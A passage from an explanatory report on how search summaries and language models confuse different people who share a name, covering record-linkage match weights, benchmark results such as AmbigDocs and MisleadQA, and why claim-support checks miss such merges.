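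Human journalists confused the two Fitzhughs even though they had different first names, as the two MacIsaacs did if the closest reports are right. Their shared profession and state probably made the mistake easier. The cause was much easier to establish than in MacIsaac's case, because anyone could compare the photograph with the man in the story. An investigator tracing the MacIsaac error would need the overview, the articles behind it and the passages that Google's system took from them.

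## How record-linkage theory weighs a shared name

A system that finds the name Tobias Fennimore on two pages has to decide how strongly the shared name suggests that both pages are about the same person. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s as record linkage, the theory of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. They assign a number to each piece of evidence, including a shared name. Their calculations show how a match on a rare full name can still be more likely wrong than right.

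### From marriage records to match weights

Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues published the basic method in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959). They wanted to know whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than others, so they had to connect children's births to their parents' marriages. The Canadian province of British Columbia had records of 34,138 births in 1955 and 114,471 marriages over ten years, but no shared number connected them, so a computer had to compare the couples' surnames, initials, birthplaces and, where available, ages. The method could not require an exact match, because about 10% of the correct pairs for live births contained a discrepancy such as a misspelt surname.

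Newcombe and colleagues gave an agreement more weight the less often it would happen by chance. Two records that both show a husband born in Switzerland and a wife born in New Zealand very probably describe the same couple, while it means little if both show a husband and wife born in British Columbia. The researchers expressed this evidence as base-2 logarithms of odds so that a computer could add it up. Each unit, or bit, doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by about 1,000.

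The method found about 98.3% of the possible links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false. In a sample with 2,174 true links, adding the couples' ages reduced the number of false links from 26 to four.

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), turned this approach into a general theory. For each field, such as surname or date of birth, it needs two probabilities:

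- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two records describe one person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they describe two people.

When a field agrees, its match weight is log₂(*m*/*u*). When it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. When either record lacks the field, the weight is zero. So if a passage has lost the paragraph with a defendant's age and home town, those fields provide no evidence for or against a match.

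Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free software for linking records, gives typical values. Two records of the same person might show the same date of birth 98% of the time, with errors accounting for the rest. Two different people might share a date of birth about once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement on date of birth therefore adds log₂(0.98/0.0001), or about 13.3 bits, to the match score, and disagreement subtracts about 5.6 bits. Agreement on sex adds only about one bit, because half of all random pairs agree.

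If the fields are independent, their weights add up. Splink also adds the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields:

*W* = log₂(prior odds) + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …

probability of a match = 2^*W* / (1 + 2^*W*)

A total of zero means a 50% chance of a match, and a total of seven means about 99%.

Software can estimate *m* and *u* without anyone labelling pairs by hand. Winkler (2000), in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, describes a method that starts with rough guesses and uses them to calculate each pair's match probability *p*. It then estimates *m* for each field again:

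new *m* = (sum of *p* over the pairs that agree on the field) / (sum of *p* over all pairs)

It does the same for *u* with 1 − *p* and repeats both steps until the values settle. This works best on large files. Fellegi and Sunter warned that such estimates can vary widely when there are few records, and ten search results are very few.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) still describes the Fellegi–Sunter framework as the canonical approach to record linkage.

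### Two thresholds and an optimality theorem

Fellegi and Sunter allowed three decisions about a pair of records. If the sum of the field weights is above an upper threshold, the pair is a link. If it is below a lower threshold, the pair is a non-link. If it is in between, the pair is a possible link, and a clerk has to examine it.

Their theorem shows that the two-threshold rule leaves the smallest proportion of pairs undecided for a clerk to review, compared with any other rule that has the same two error rates. The office first chooses the error rates it will accept, which are the share of non-matching pairs that it links and the share of matching pairs that it rejects.

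This is because the patterns of agreement and disagreement with the highest *m*/*u* produce the most true links for each false one. The office should therefore accept pairs in descending order of *m*/*u* until it has used up its allowance of false links. For the same reason, it should reject pairs starting from the lowest *m*/*u*. Any other choice would settle fewer pairs for the same allowance.

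The theorem assumes that the office knows the true *m* and *u* for each whole pattern and has already chosen which fields to compare. It doesn't assume that the fields are independent. Fellegi and Sunter added that assumption later because there are far too many patterns to estimate a separate probability for each.

The theorem also holds whatever proportion of pairs truly match, because both error rates are conditional on whether a pair truly matches. An optimal rule with a tiny false-link rate can therefore still produce mostly false links, and this can easily happen with names.

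### Three other people with the same name

Suppose a country has 40 million people. A user searches for one of them, and three others have the same full name. The search returns a page that contains the name.

If everyone in the country is equally likely to be the subject of a page, the prior odds are about 1 to 40 million, or −25.3 bits. Let *m* be 0.95, because a page about the right person may use a nickname or misspell the name. Of the other 40 million or so people, three have the name, so *u* is 3/40,000,000. The match weight is log₂(0.95 × 40,000,000 / 3), or about 23.6 bits.

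That is nearly twice as much evidence as a shared date of birth provides, but it isn't enough to overcome the prior odds against a match. The total is about −1.7 bits, which makes the probability of a match 0.24.

Now suppose the page also places its subject in the region where the user's person lives. A fortieth of the population lives there, so *u* seems to be 0.025. If *m* is 0.9, the agreement adds log₂(0.9/0.025), or 5.2 bits, and the probability rises to 0.92.

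| Evidence | Weight in bits | Total in bits | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −25.3 | 1 in 40 million |
| Name agrees | +23.6 | −1.7 | 0.24 |
| Region also agrees, *u* = 0.025 | +5.2 | +3.5 | 0.92 |
| Region also agrees, *u* = 0.6 | +0.6 | −1.1 | 0.32 |

After the name agrees, the odds that the page is about the right person are 0.95 to 3. The 0.95 is the chance that a page about that person uses the name, and the 3 is the number of other people who have it. The size of the population cancels out, so the odds would be the same in a country of 400 million if three other people had the name.

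The example also shows that most links can be false even when the false-link rate is low. A rule that linked every page with the right name would falsely link only three of the roughly 40 million wrong people. But about three-quarters of its links would be false, because there is only one right person to find. Newcombe and colleagues described a related problem in 1959: they expected false links to increase in proportion to the size of the marriage file.

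The assumption that everyone is equally likely to be on the web is crude. If only one of the three namesakes has appeared online, the probability that a page with the matching name is about the person the user wants is about 0.49 instead of 0.24. If that person has never appeared online, every page with the name is about somebody else.

### When a surname belongs to a region

Changing only *u* for the region lowers the page's probability from 0.92 to 0.32, as the last row of the table shows.

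The value of 0.025 is the chance that a random person lives in the region. But the system has already found that the name agrees, so it could only confuse the right person with one of the three namesakes. The calculation should therefore use the chance that a given namesake lives there, which might be 0.6 if the surname is concentrated in the region. In that case, assuming that name and region are independent overstates the evidence by a factor of 24, or about 4.6 bits.

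A mismatched region is also weaker evidence than it seems. A page that gives a different region would reduce the probability of a match to about 3% if *u* is 0.025, but only to about 7% if *u* is 0.6.

Surnames often cluster in this way. Newcombe and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the surname pairs in British Columbia's marriage file occurred only once, even after the names were reduced to phonetic codes. But one pair of East Indian names appeared in about 100 marriages, because custom passed one name from father to son and the other from mother to daughter. They also note that when two brothers marry two sisters, both couples have the same pair of surnames, however rare the names are. The MacIsaac mix-up may have involved such a cluster, since both men had ties to Atlantic Canada.

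Relatives can share a full name too. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reproduces a few public voter records from one North Carolina county. Two of the voters have the same first name, middle initial and surname, but one is a "Jr" aged 26 and the other a "Sr" aged 55. They are presumably father and son, so it is no coincidence that they live in the same county.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be quite robust to this problem if the files contained enough identifying information. The example supports them. If the page also gives the right age, with *m* at 0.95 and *u* at 0.02, the probability of a match becomes 0.998 when the calculation wrongly assumes that name and region are independent, and 0.96 when it doesn't. Both figures would probably lead to the same decision. The assumption distorts the probability most when a page gives only a name and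 one related detail, as a short passage often does.

Winkler cautions that the two-threshold rule may not be optimal when software wrongly assumes independence in estimating the rule's weights. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns users about columns that predict each other, such as city and postcode or gender and first name, and describes the problem as particularly serious when all the columns are highly correlated.

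### Rare names and famous people

A rarer name has a smaller *u*, so agreement on it carries more weight. In Winkler's example, two records are less likely to agree by chance on Zabrinsky than on Smith. Software that uses one average weight for all surnames will overrate a match on Smith and underrate one on Zabrinsky.

In the country of 40 million, a name with 3,000 other bearers would provide about 13.6 bits of evidence, ten fewer than the name with three. If two records shared only that name, the probability that they referred to the same person would be about 0.03%. A shared region, treated as independent of the name, would raise it only to about 1%.

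But a name can seem rarer than it is. Binette and Steorts cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of medical research, which found that more than two-thirds of its authors shared a name with at least one other author. Nearly 16,000 papers had an author listed as "J. Lee". Initials make the problem worse because many first names start with the same letter. Rare surnames are also most likely to belong to a few families in one place, so a shared region may add less evidence for a rare name than for a common one.

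Someone who searches for a name without further details probably means its best-known bearer, so it makes sense to show pages about that person first. But a page still describes the person its author wrote about, no matter how many people are searching for someone else with the same name.

Suppose that 99% of searches for a name are for a singer, and a court report with that name describes a plumber. A system might use the 99% as its prior probability that the report is about the singer. If the mismatch in occupation multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, the probability is still 84%. If the system had instead assumed at the start that the report was equally likely to be about either person, the probability would be 5%. Using search share as the prior would tend to attach other people's records to whoever was most famous.

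Fame can still help when a passage contains only a name, because more pages exist about famous people. Other details in the passage should be able to outweigh fame. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) shows this with a program that matches names in a text to database entries. The program had encountered "Mercury" as the planet 53 times and as the Roman god 16 times, but it correctly chose the god in a mythological context.

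### How one false merge spreads

The calculation so far compares one page with one person. A system that sorts many pages usually compares them in pairs and then combines the matches into groups. If page A matches page B, and B matches page C, it puts all three in one group, even if A and C would not match directly.

This makes a single error serious. Suppose a search returns ten pages about Fennimore the surveyor and six about Fennimore the car dealer. There are 60 ways to pair a surveyor page with a dealer page, and one false link is enough to merge all 16 pages and attribute the dealer's whole record to the surveyor.

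If each of the 60 comparisons had a 1% chance of a false link and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false link would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Real errors tend to involve the same few vague pages, so the figure could be lower. But a single vague page can link the two men. A list that mentions only "T. Fennimore" contradicts neither man's details, so it may match pages about both.

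The original theory doesn't prevent this, because it treats each pair of records as a separate problem. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that this can't strictly be right, since the results of three comparisons among four records often determine the fourth. *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023) notes that one record can therefore also match several records in the other file. Analysts can correct this by requiring one-to-one links when each file lists a person only once. That doesn't work for web pages, because one person may appear on dozens of them.

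### From tidy records to web pages

Binette and Steorts describe record linkage as four steps. Software divides records into common fields, selects groups of records worth comparing, decides which ones match, and combines each set of matches into one record. In a search-based summary, the search for a name similarly selects the pages and the written answer combines them, but the matching step in between is the most likely to be missing.

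The organisers of the Web People Search evaluations, which began in 2007, gave research teams the top search results for a person's name and asked them to group the pages by person, without saying how many people there were. The teams had to extract clues such as places, employers and associates from ordinary text before they could compare the pages. A search-based AI system has the same task whenever it writes a summary from more than one page mentioning the same name.

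Research databases face a more orderly version of the same problem, because they need to assign each paper to the right author. In *LEAD*, Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025) set out to match entries in Italy's official register of academics to author profiles in Scopus, a database of publications. Two associate professors called Davide Rossi worked at the University of Bologna, one in computer science and the other in electronic engineering. They shared a name, gender, rank, university and city, so none of those fields could distinguish them.

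The works they cited did separate them. Tuccari and colleagues measured the share of references in a Scopus profile that also appeared in papers by Italian academics in the field listed in the register. For the electronic engineer, the overlap was 92.2% with the correct profile and 5.7% with his namesake's. In the theory's terms, this evidence has a very low *u*, because a person in another field rarely cites the same works by chance.

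The researchers tested several methods on 606 difficult candidate matches, 394 of which they had confirmed by hand as correct. One method accepted a match if the overlap was above 15%. Another used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge each candidate from the papers' titles and keywords. LEAD combines the two by automatically accepting candidates with a high overlap and sending the others to the language model with the extra evidence.

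| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference overlap | 96.6% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 2 seconds |
| Language model | 97.7% | 89.8% | 93.6% | 90 minutes |
| LEAD | 96.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 31 minutes |

These percentages imply that LEAD found about 17 more correct matches than reference overlap alone, but also accepted about two more wrong ones. This follows from its design, because the language model checks only the candidates that the overlap test would have rejected. It can repair false splits but can't undo a false merge. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each method with the settings that worked best on these 606 cases.

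Low overlap didn't always mean a different person. One academic had two genuine Scopus profiles with overlaps of 3.9% and 1.7%, both lower than the 5.7% for the wrong Davide Rossi, so no single overlap threshold could have classified all three profiles correctly. The language model correctly accepted both of the academic's profiles.

### A knowledge base that uses names as identifiers

Names cause even more trouble when a database uses them as identifiers. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, published in August 2026, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski aimed to avoid this problem in GPTKB 2.0, a database of facts drawn from a language model's memory.

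The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the people and things named in those facts, and so on. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich". Amalric is an actor, and Munich here is a 2005 film. If entities are identified only by name, the film gets confused with the capital of Bavaria.

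GPTKB 2.0 gives each entry its own number and a short description. When a name comes up, another model, GPT-5-mini, receives the triple and up to five similar entries with their descriptions. It can choose one of those entries, "None of the above" or "Unsure". If it chooses "None of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new item, and GPT-5-mini checks it against existing entries that have exactly the same name.

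GPTKB 2.0 has about 1.6 million entries. If it had used names as identifiers, the same material would have produced 2.3 million, because one thing often has several names. It would also have merged 131,990 different people, places and things that share 41,275 names. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1". A stricter rule about spelling could not have fixed both the false splits and the false merges.

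A smaller comparison, about ancient Babylon, produced the same mistake with people. The version that used names as identifiers merged different men called Zechariah.

Hu and colleagues checked samples of GPTKB 2.0's decisions by hand. When it merged items with the same name, it was right in 98 of 100 cases, and all 100 pairs of same-name entries it kept apart were truly different. It was less reliable when it merged items with different names, making nine errors in 100. The second check seems to matter, since a version without it merged five of 100 items that should have become new entries into existing ones.

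One remaining false merge involved two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga. The first died in 1550 and the second married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622, so their dates alone would have separated them. But they belonged to the same family, and the rare surname and shared background made them look like one person.

These results show that a language model can separate namesakes well when it is given descriptions and asked a specific question about identity. But they come from the model's own memory, which GPT-5.1 can use to write a missing description itself. It can't do that when it reads a passage about an unknown car dealer in Exeter.

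### Where a language model differs

The theory is a useful standard for judging a search summary, but it doesn't describe how a language model writes one. The model computes no explicit match weight for a name or a town, so an engineer has no total to compare with a threshold. Some of the same evidence may still affect the model's output, which probably reflects, at least roughly, that Smith is common and Fennimore is rare.

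Extra evidence should improve a well-calibrated calculation, but it does not always improve a language model's judgment. In the LEAD tests, Llama found 89.8% of the correct matches from titles and keywords alone. Adding the reference overlap raised this to 92.4%. When the researchers also added each candidate's likely field, predicted from their co-authors, the figure fell to 84.2%, even though the prompt warned that the added information might be wrong. A linkage model with accurate weights would have given a weak clue little weight, but Llama apparently gave it enough to override better evidence.

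In other ways a language model has the advantage. *FlexRL* (2026) notes that reducing records to a list of agreements discards some of their information. Splink isn't designed for records that are only one column of loose text, which is roughly what a web passage is. A language model can read such a passage directly, and may detect that a prison sentence and a teaching career could not have overlapped, even if nobody defined a field for that.

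The model also has no "possible link" outcome unless engineers build one in. LEAD's prompt requires a yes or a no. GPTKB 2.0's first check allows "Unsure", which leaves the item without an identifier, but its second check does not. A model writing a search summary usually has a question to answer and some passages to draw on, and the task doesn't require it to decide separately whether those passages are about the same person. The right thresholds would depend on how serious each kind of error is, but a system needs a third option before it can use two thresholds. At a probability of 0.24 or 0.32, a clerk would set the page aside and look for a date of birth, but a summary can write "he" without settling whether the page is about the same person.

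## How language models read pages about several people with one name

Researchers test how language models handle pages about several people who share a name by giving the models such pages and checking what they write. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) provides a large collection of questions for this purpose, which later tests have reused. Its opening example is "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", asked alongside pages about several men called Michael Jordan.

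### Questions with several right answers

Lee and colleagues started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that a name could refer to. They split the articles into 100-word passages. For each name, they looked for two passages from different articles that shared a run of four to nine words, since such passages tend to cover similar subjects. GPT-4 wrote a question that the two passages answered differently. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the researchers trained a smaller model on its questions to write most of the collection. They then searched the other articles for more answers to each question.

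The result was 36,098 questions about 102,624 people, places and things, with an average of 2.92 correct answers per question. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers found four with a wrong answer and two with a passage that discussed more than one bearer of the name. Many of the questions are about places or things rather than people. One asks about the main use of Lake Whitney, a name shared by a flood-control reservoir in Texas and a lake in Connecticut that supplies water.

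In the main test, each model received up to five passages, all of them correct, so bad retrieval couldn't cause its mistakes. The prompt also put the article's full title, such as "Griswold House (Guilford, Connecticut)", before each passage. A search system that takes a passage from the middle of a court report may give its model much less help.

### Two senators called Grundy

The researchers sorted the answers into five types. One question is where Judge Day was born, and its passages describe three judges, born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio.

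- A **complete** answer gives each judge's full name and state.
- A **partial** answer does this for only one or two of them.
- An **ambiguous** answer gives one state without identifying the judge, as in "Judge Day was born in Ohio."
- A **merged** answer gives several states without identifying the judges, as in "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio."
- The last type is **no answer**.

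Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most problematic. An ambiguous answer can be useful if nearly everyone who types the name means the same person.

Another question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from December 1929 to December 1930. Llama2 7B answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, attributing both men's terms to one person. GPT-4 gave the correct dates for each senator. Mistral 7B named only Felix Grundy, while Llama2 13B and GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates without his first name.

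A program sorted the answers automatically. Suppose a question has *m* right answers. Let *p* be the number that the model gives together with the full name, or at least some distinguishing part of it, and *q* the number that it gives without one. The rules are:

- complete: *p* = *m*
- partial: *p* is at least 1 but less than *m*, and *q* = 0
- ambiguous: *p* = 0 and *q* = 1
- no answer: *p* = *q* = 0
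- merged: anything else

The program agreed with a human judge almost as well as two human judges agreed with each other. But it only checks whether words appear somewhere in the answer, so it would mark an answer complete even if the model gave each Grundy the other's dates. The researchers saw no such swaps in the 600 answers they read.

### What changes when a second page arrives

The main score, entity-answer recall, multiplies two fractions for each person and averages the results:

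recall = (1/*m*) × Σ R(nameᵢ, *y*) × R(answerᵢ, *y*)

Here *y* is the model's answer, and R is the share of the words in the correct name or answer that also appear in *y*. Only the distinguishing part of a name counts, such as "Felix" in "Felix Grundy". An answer with correct dates therefore scores zero unless it also indicates whose they are.

The researchers also tested the models with one passage at a time, and with two worked examples of complete answers in the prompt.

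| Model | Recall, one passage | Recall, several passages | Complete answers | Merged answers | Complete, with examples | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.770 | 0.372 | 26.9% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 32.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| Llama2 13B | 0.762 | 0.244 | 12.9% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.764 | 0.234 | 7.0% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 18.6% |
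| GPT-4 | 0.816 | 0.473 | 38.9% | 21.0% | 58.6% | 12.8% |

All the models scored at least 0.76 when they read one passage alone, but none scored above 0.473 when they read several. Since the models could mostly find the right answer in a single passage, the trouble came from handling several together.

The two scores aren't quite comparable because a model got credit in the one-passage test for the shared name alone, such as "Senator Grundy." It is fairer to ignore names and score only how much of the right answers the models gave. By that measure, GPT-4 fell from 0.855 to 0.632, and Llama2 13B from 0.768 to 0.441. Part of this smaller drop comes from models leaving out answers. A model that reports only Felix Grundy's term loses half the marks without mixing anyone up. The rate of merged answers measures confusion better, and it was about one in five for every model.

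The worked examples helped GPT-4 most, raising its complete answers from 38.9% to 58.6% and cutting its merged answers from 21.0% to 12.8%. One example began with the statement that the passages mentioned two Griswold Houses. The original prompt had only instructed the models to answer from the passages, so GPT-4 may already have been able to separate the people, and the examples may only have shown that the question called for it. The other models' merged answers barely changed, even where their complete answers rose.

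The models merged people even when they copied closely from the passages. On average, at least 84% of the words in each model's answers also appeared in the passages, and about 90% did for GPT-4. Llama2 7B's answer about Senator Grundy copied every date correctly, but the words "and again" made it false by joining different people, much as "However" joined the two men called Battle.

Results were worse with a real search. When a retrieval program chose the five passages, an average of only 1.2 were correct, and GPT-4's recall fell to 0.265. All of these figures are out of date because developers have long since replaced the models.

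### When the better-known person wins

A model can merge two people only if it receives information about both, and often it never receives the less famous person's page. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) studied this with questions that contain enough information to identify one person. For "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", which is about a trombonist, the retrieval program BLINK ranked the article on President Lincoln first, the one on his assassin John Wilkes Booth second, and the trombonist's sixth.

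The researchers collected 2,093 names shared by people in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They used page views to determine the best-known bearer of each name. The table shows how four retrieval programs did on questions about the best-known bearers and about the others who share their names. A "wrong namesake" means the program ranked an article about another person with that name above the right one.

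| Program | Right article first, best-known | Right article first, others | Wrong namesake, best-known | Wrong namesake, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

TF-IDF counts matching words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it has no information about who is famous. Chen and colleagues suggest that it still favours famous people because their articles are longer and repeat the matching words more often. In a small study, seven volunteers picked the right person's article from three every time, while the best program did so 79.6% of the time.

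The bias seems to come more from retrieval than from reading. When the researchers gave the answering models the right article, the gap between famous and obscure people mostly disappeared. On one task, filling in a missing fact about a person, the F-scores were 85.0% for the best-known person with each name and 83.5% for the others. This evidence is limited, because the models had only the right article, so the experiment can't show which person a model would choose if it had pages about both.

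Popularity bias is a different error from merging. It replaces the trombonist with the president, which a user who wanted the trombonist will probably notice. It may even prevent some merges by keeping the obscure person's pages out of the results. It also doesn't easily explain the overview about Ashley MacIsaac. The fiddler was presumably much better known than the other MacIsaac, so a bias towards fame should have favoured pages about him.

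### More pages for one person than the other

The number of pages about each person also matters. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, used web searches to find extra passages for questions from *AmbigDocs*. In one test, each question had two right answers, one with a single supporting passage and the other with one to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by up to 8% because it increasingly left out the answer with less support. A summary could similarly leave out someone with one page if a namesake has several.

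The researchers' full collection, RAMDocs, has 500 questions and also includes irrelevant passages and passages with planted errors. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The right answers are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor, but a false passage gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and none of the planted ones. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.2% on *AmbigDocs* questions but 32.6% on RAMDocs. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% and 25.0%.

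The researchers gave each passage to a separate copy of the model, let the copies compare answers for up to three rounds, and had the model combine the results. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 63.0% on *AmbigDocs* questions and 28.0% on RAMDocs. Another method, Astute RAG, sorts passages into groups that agree with one another and answers from the most reliable group. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on *AmbigDocs* questions to 15.0%. If a system treats two men with the same name as one, their different birth years look like a contradiction, and resolving it discards a correct answer.

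We can learn little about merging from these scores, however. According to the researchers' description, the scoring rule checks that an answer contains 1963 and 1956, but not that it connects each year to the right man, so "Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and 1956" would pass. The gains from separate reading therefore show that the answers were more complete, but not necessarily that the models mixed up fewer people.

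### When only the wrong page turns up

A user usually has one person in mind. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation, with questions that identify one bearer of a shared name. One question is about the 2010 population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio. The model receives a true statement about the Adams Township in Coshocton County. It then chooses between the correct figure (2,091), the Coshocton County figure (790), two other figures and "Insufficient information".

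The collection has 192 questions about namesakes, all based on *AmbigDocs*. The researchers tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. When the models read only the passage about the namesake, they switched to the answer in that passage 73.6% of the time on average, but only 4.9% of the time when they also read the right passage.

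The first figure needs some care because many of the models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Without a passage, they answered only about 30% of the namesake questions correctly, and choosing at random among the four substantive answers would have got 25% right. The models therefore often had no real knowledge to abandon. The result is still relevant to obscure people, about whom a model also knows little. The models could have chosen "Insufficient information", and the passage stated that it was about another county, but they mostly used its answer anyway. OpenAI's o3 did much the same when fan fiction was its only source.

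The 4.9% figure is more encouraging. It suggests that even fairly small models can match a page to the right person or place when the question makes clear which one is meant and the right page is present.

Models sometimes used a page even when they could identify it as the wrong one. In a separate check, which also covered passages about the wrong year or location, the models correctly classified 62.4% of the misleading passages as not applying to the question. They still chose the misleading answer in 20.3% of those cases. The classification and the answer came from separate requests, so the models may not have detected the mismatch while answering.

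The researchers also told the models to use only evidence that applied to the question and to abstain if there was none. Across all types of question, when the models had only the misleading passage, this instruction cut misleading answers from 29.3% to 15.1% and raised abstentions, the correct response, from 12.2% to 77.9%. But it also reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only the correct passage.

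### Agents that keep searching

Newer systems can search again if the first results aren't enough, which should help them find every match for a name. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models search a copy of Wikipedia repeatedly to answer 3,600 multi-step questions, half of which contain an ambiguous name. One question asks which actors in the film *The Heat* have won an Academy Award, but several films have that title.

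On the questions with ambiguous names, 91% of the answers GPT-5 listed were right, but it found only 48% of the right answers and gave the exact full set for 13% of the questions. On the other questions, it found 71% of the right answers and gave the exact full set for 21%. Most of its failures involved information its searches never retrieved, and it made far fewer mistakes in using the pages it did retrieve. Asking GPT-5 to work out the possible meanings of a name before searching raised the share of right answers it found by 13 percentage points.

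GPT-5's main weakness here was overlooking some of the people who shared a name, and there is little sign that it often mixed them up. Overlooking someone can still harm a user. If an agent finds only one Tobias Fennimore, a car dealer, it may describe him to someone who is about to hire a surveyor with the same name, with no hint that there are two.

Agents also mistake one thing for two. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) reports that research agents commonly fail to notice when two entries under different names refer to the same thing, so their lists contain duplicates.

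No comparable test seems to measure how often the models behind search summaries in late 2026 merge people with the same name. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to find conflicting passages in RAMDocs, not to answer its questions.

Some current models ask what the user means. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 66 of 105 Irish queries without clarification. Three other models answered, and some of their answers were about Ohio, presumably because Ohio also has a Dublin. The ambiguity seems to have been about places rather than people, but the results show that current models can respond very differently to the same unclear query.

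### People without a Wikipedia article

*AmbigDocs*, the Abe Lincoln questions and *DEEPAMBIGQA* all rely on Wikipedia or Wikidata to show that a name is shared. Most people aren't in either. Two men called Tobias Fennimore, for example, have no disambiguation page, so a system would have to work out from ordinary web pages that they are different people.

A model's memory is likely to be little help in telling apart people who share a name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether 36 models recognised various people, including 80 authors of the system card for GPT-5, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its safety tests. As a group, these authors scored no better than invented people, even though the prompts gave each person's role, employer and field. If models don't recognise people who helped to document a famous AI system, they are unlikely to have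 enough information about a surveyor in Carlisle to distinguish him from a car dealer in Exeter with the same name.

Wikipedia articles also identify people unusually well. They tend to open with a full name, dates and an occupation, while a passage from a news report may contain only a surname. Such details mattered in *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which tested language models on historical figures from the Mongol world. The test included five pairs of mentions in which two different people had exactly the same name. Given only the names, five models got every pair wrong. Given details from the sources, such as dates, relatives and political setting, they abstained on one decision and got all the others right. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the arithmetic of match weights.

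Lee and colleagues may also have made namesakes easier to notice by choosing passages that give different answers to the same question, such as two sets of dates in the Senate. The conflict is a clue that the passages describe two people. In the worst real mix-ups, the facts don't conflict so openly. One person's teaching post and another's prison sentence answer different questions, so a model asked for a short biography can include both.

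Finally, users don't always need an answer that covers everyone with the name. Someone who types only "Tobias Fennimore" may be glad to learn that there are two. But if the homeowner asks about Tobias Fennimore the Carlisle surveyor, the best answer describes the surveyor and leaves out the car dealer's fraud conviction. *AmbigDocs* would score that answer against both men's records and count it as only partial.

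## Why source-support checks miss both errors, and how to measure them

Researchers usually check a search summary by splitting it into claims and looking for each claim in the pages it cites. This catches invented claims well, but it misses a joke repeated as fact or a namesake's conviction attributed to the wrong person, because a cited page does contain the claim.

### What an automatic check compares

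Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe a recent check of this kind in detail. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first split each overview into single facts and rewrote each one to make sense on its own, which meant replacing pronouns with names. It then compared these claims with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave each claim one of five labels:

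- **Clear:** a page states the claim directly.
- **Vague:** the pages support it only in broader or less specific terms.
- **Ambiguous:** the pages conflict.
- **Incorrect:** a page contradicts it.
- **Omitted:** no page supports it.

"Clear" and "Vague" count as supported. The check can catch small errors. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, and the model labelled this "Incorrect" because, according to a cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

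The invented Port Ellery overview would easily pass, since the humour site's article states everything in it. The checking model probably wouldn't receive the site's motto, because Xu and colleagues' software keeps the main article and discards headers and footers. Even if it did, its task would be to decide whether the article supports the claim, which it does.

In the Fennimore example, the rewriting step would hide the error by replacing "he" with the name both men share. The checking model would receive the whole newspaper report, including the defendant's trade and city, but nothing in the rewritten claim would conflict with those details.

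The "Ambiguous" label might flag a mix-up between two people if their pages gave different birth years. It wouldn't flag the Jeffery Battle mix-up, because a teaching post and another man's prison sentence don't contradict each other.

Xu and colleagues had two annotators review 100 of their checker's labels, 20 of each kind, and the final human label matched in 98 cases. But the annotators applied the same five definitions as the model, so their agreement is good evidence that the model applies those definitions reliably. It doesn't show that the definitions can catch satire or mix-ups between people who share a name.

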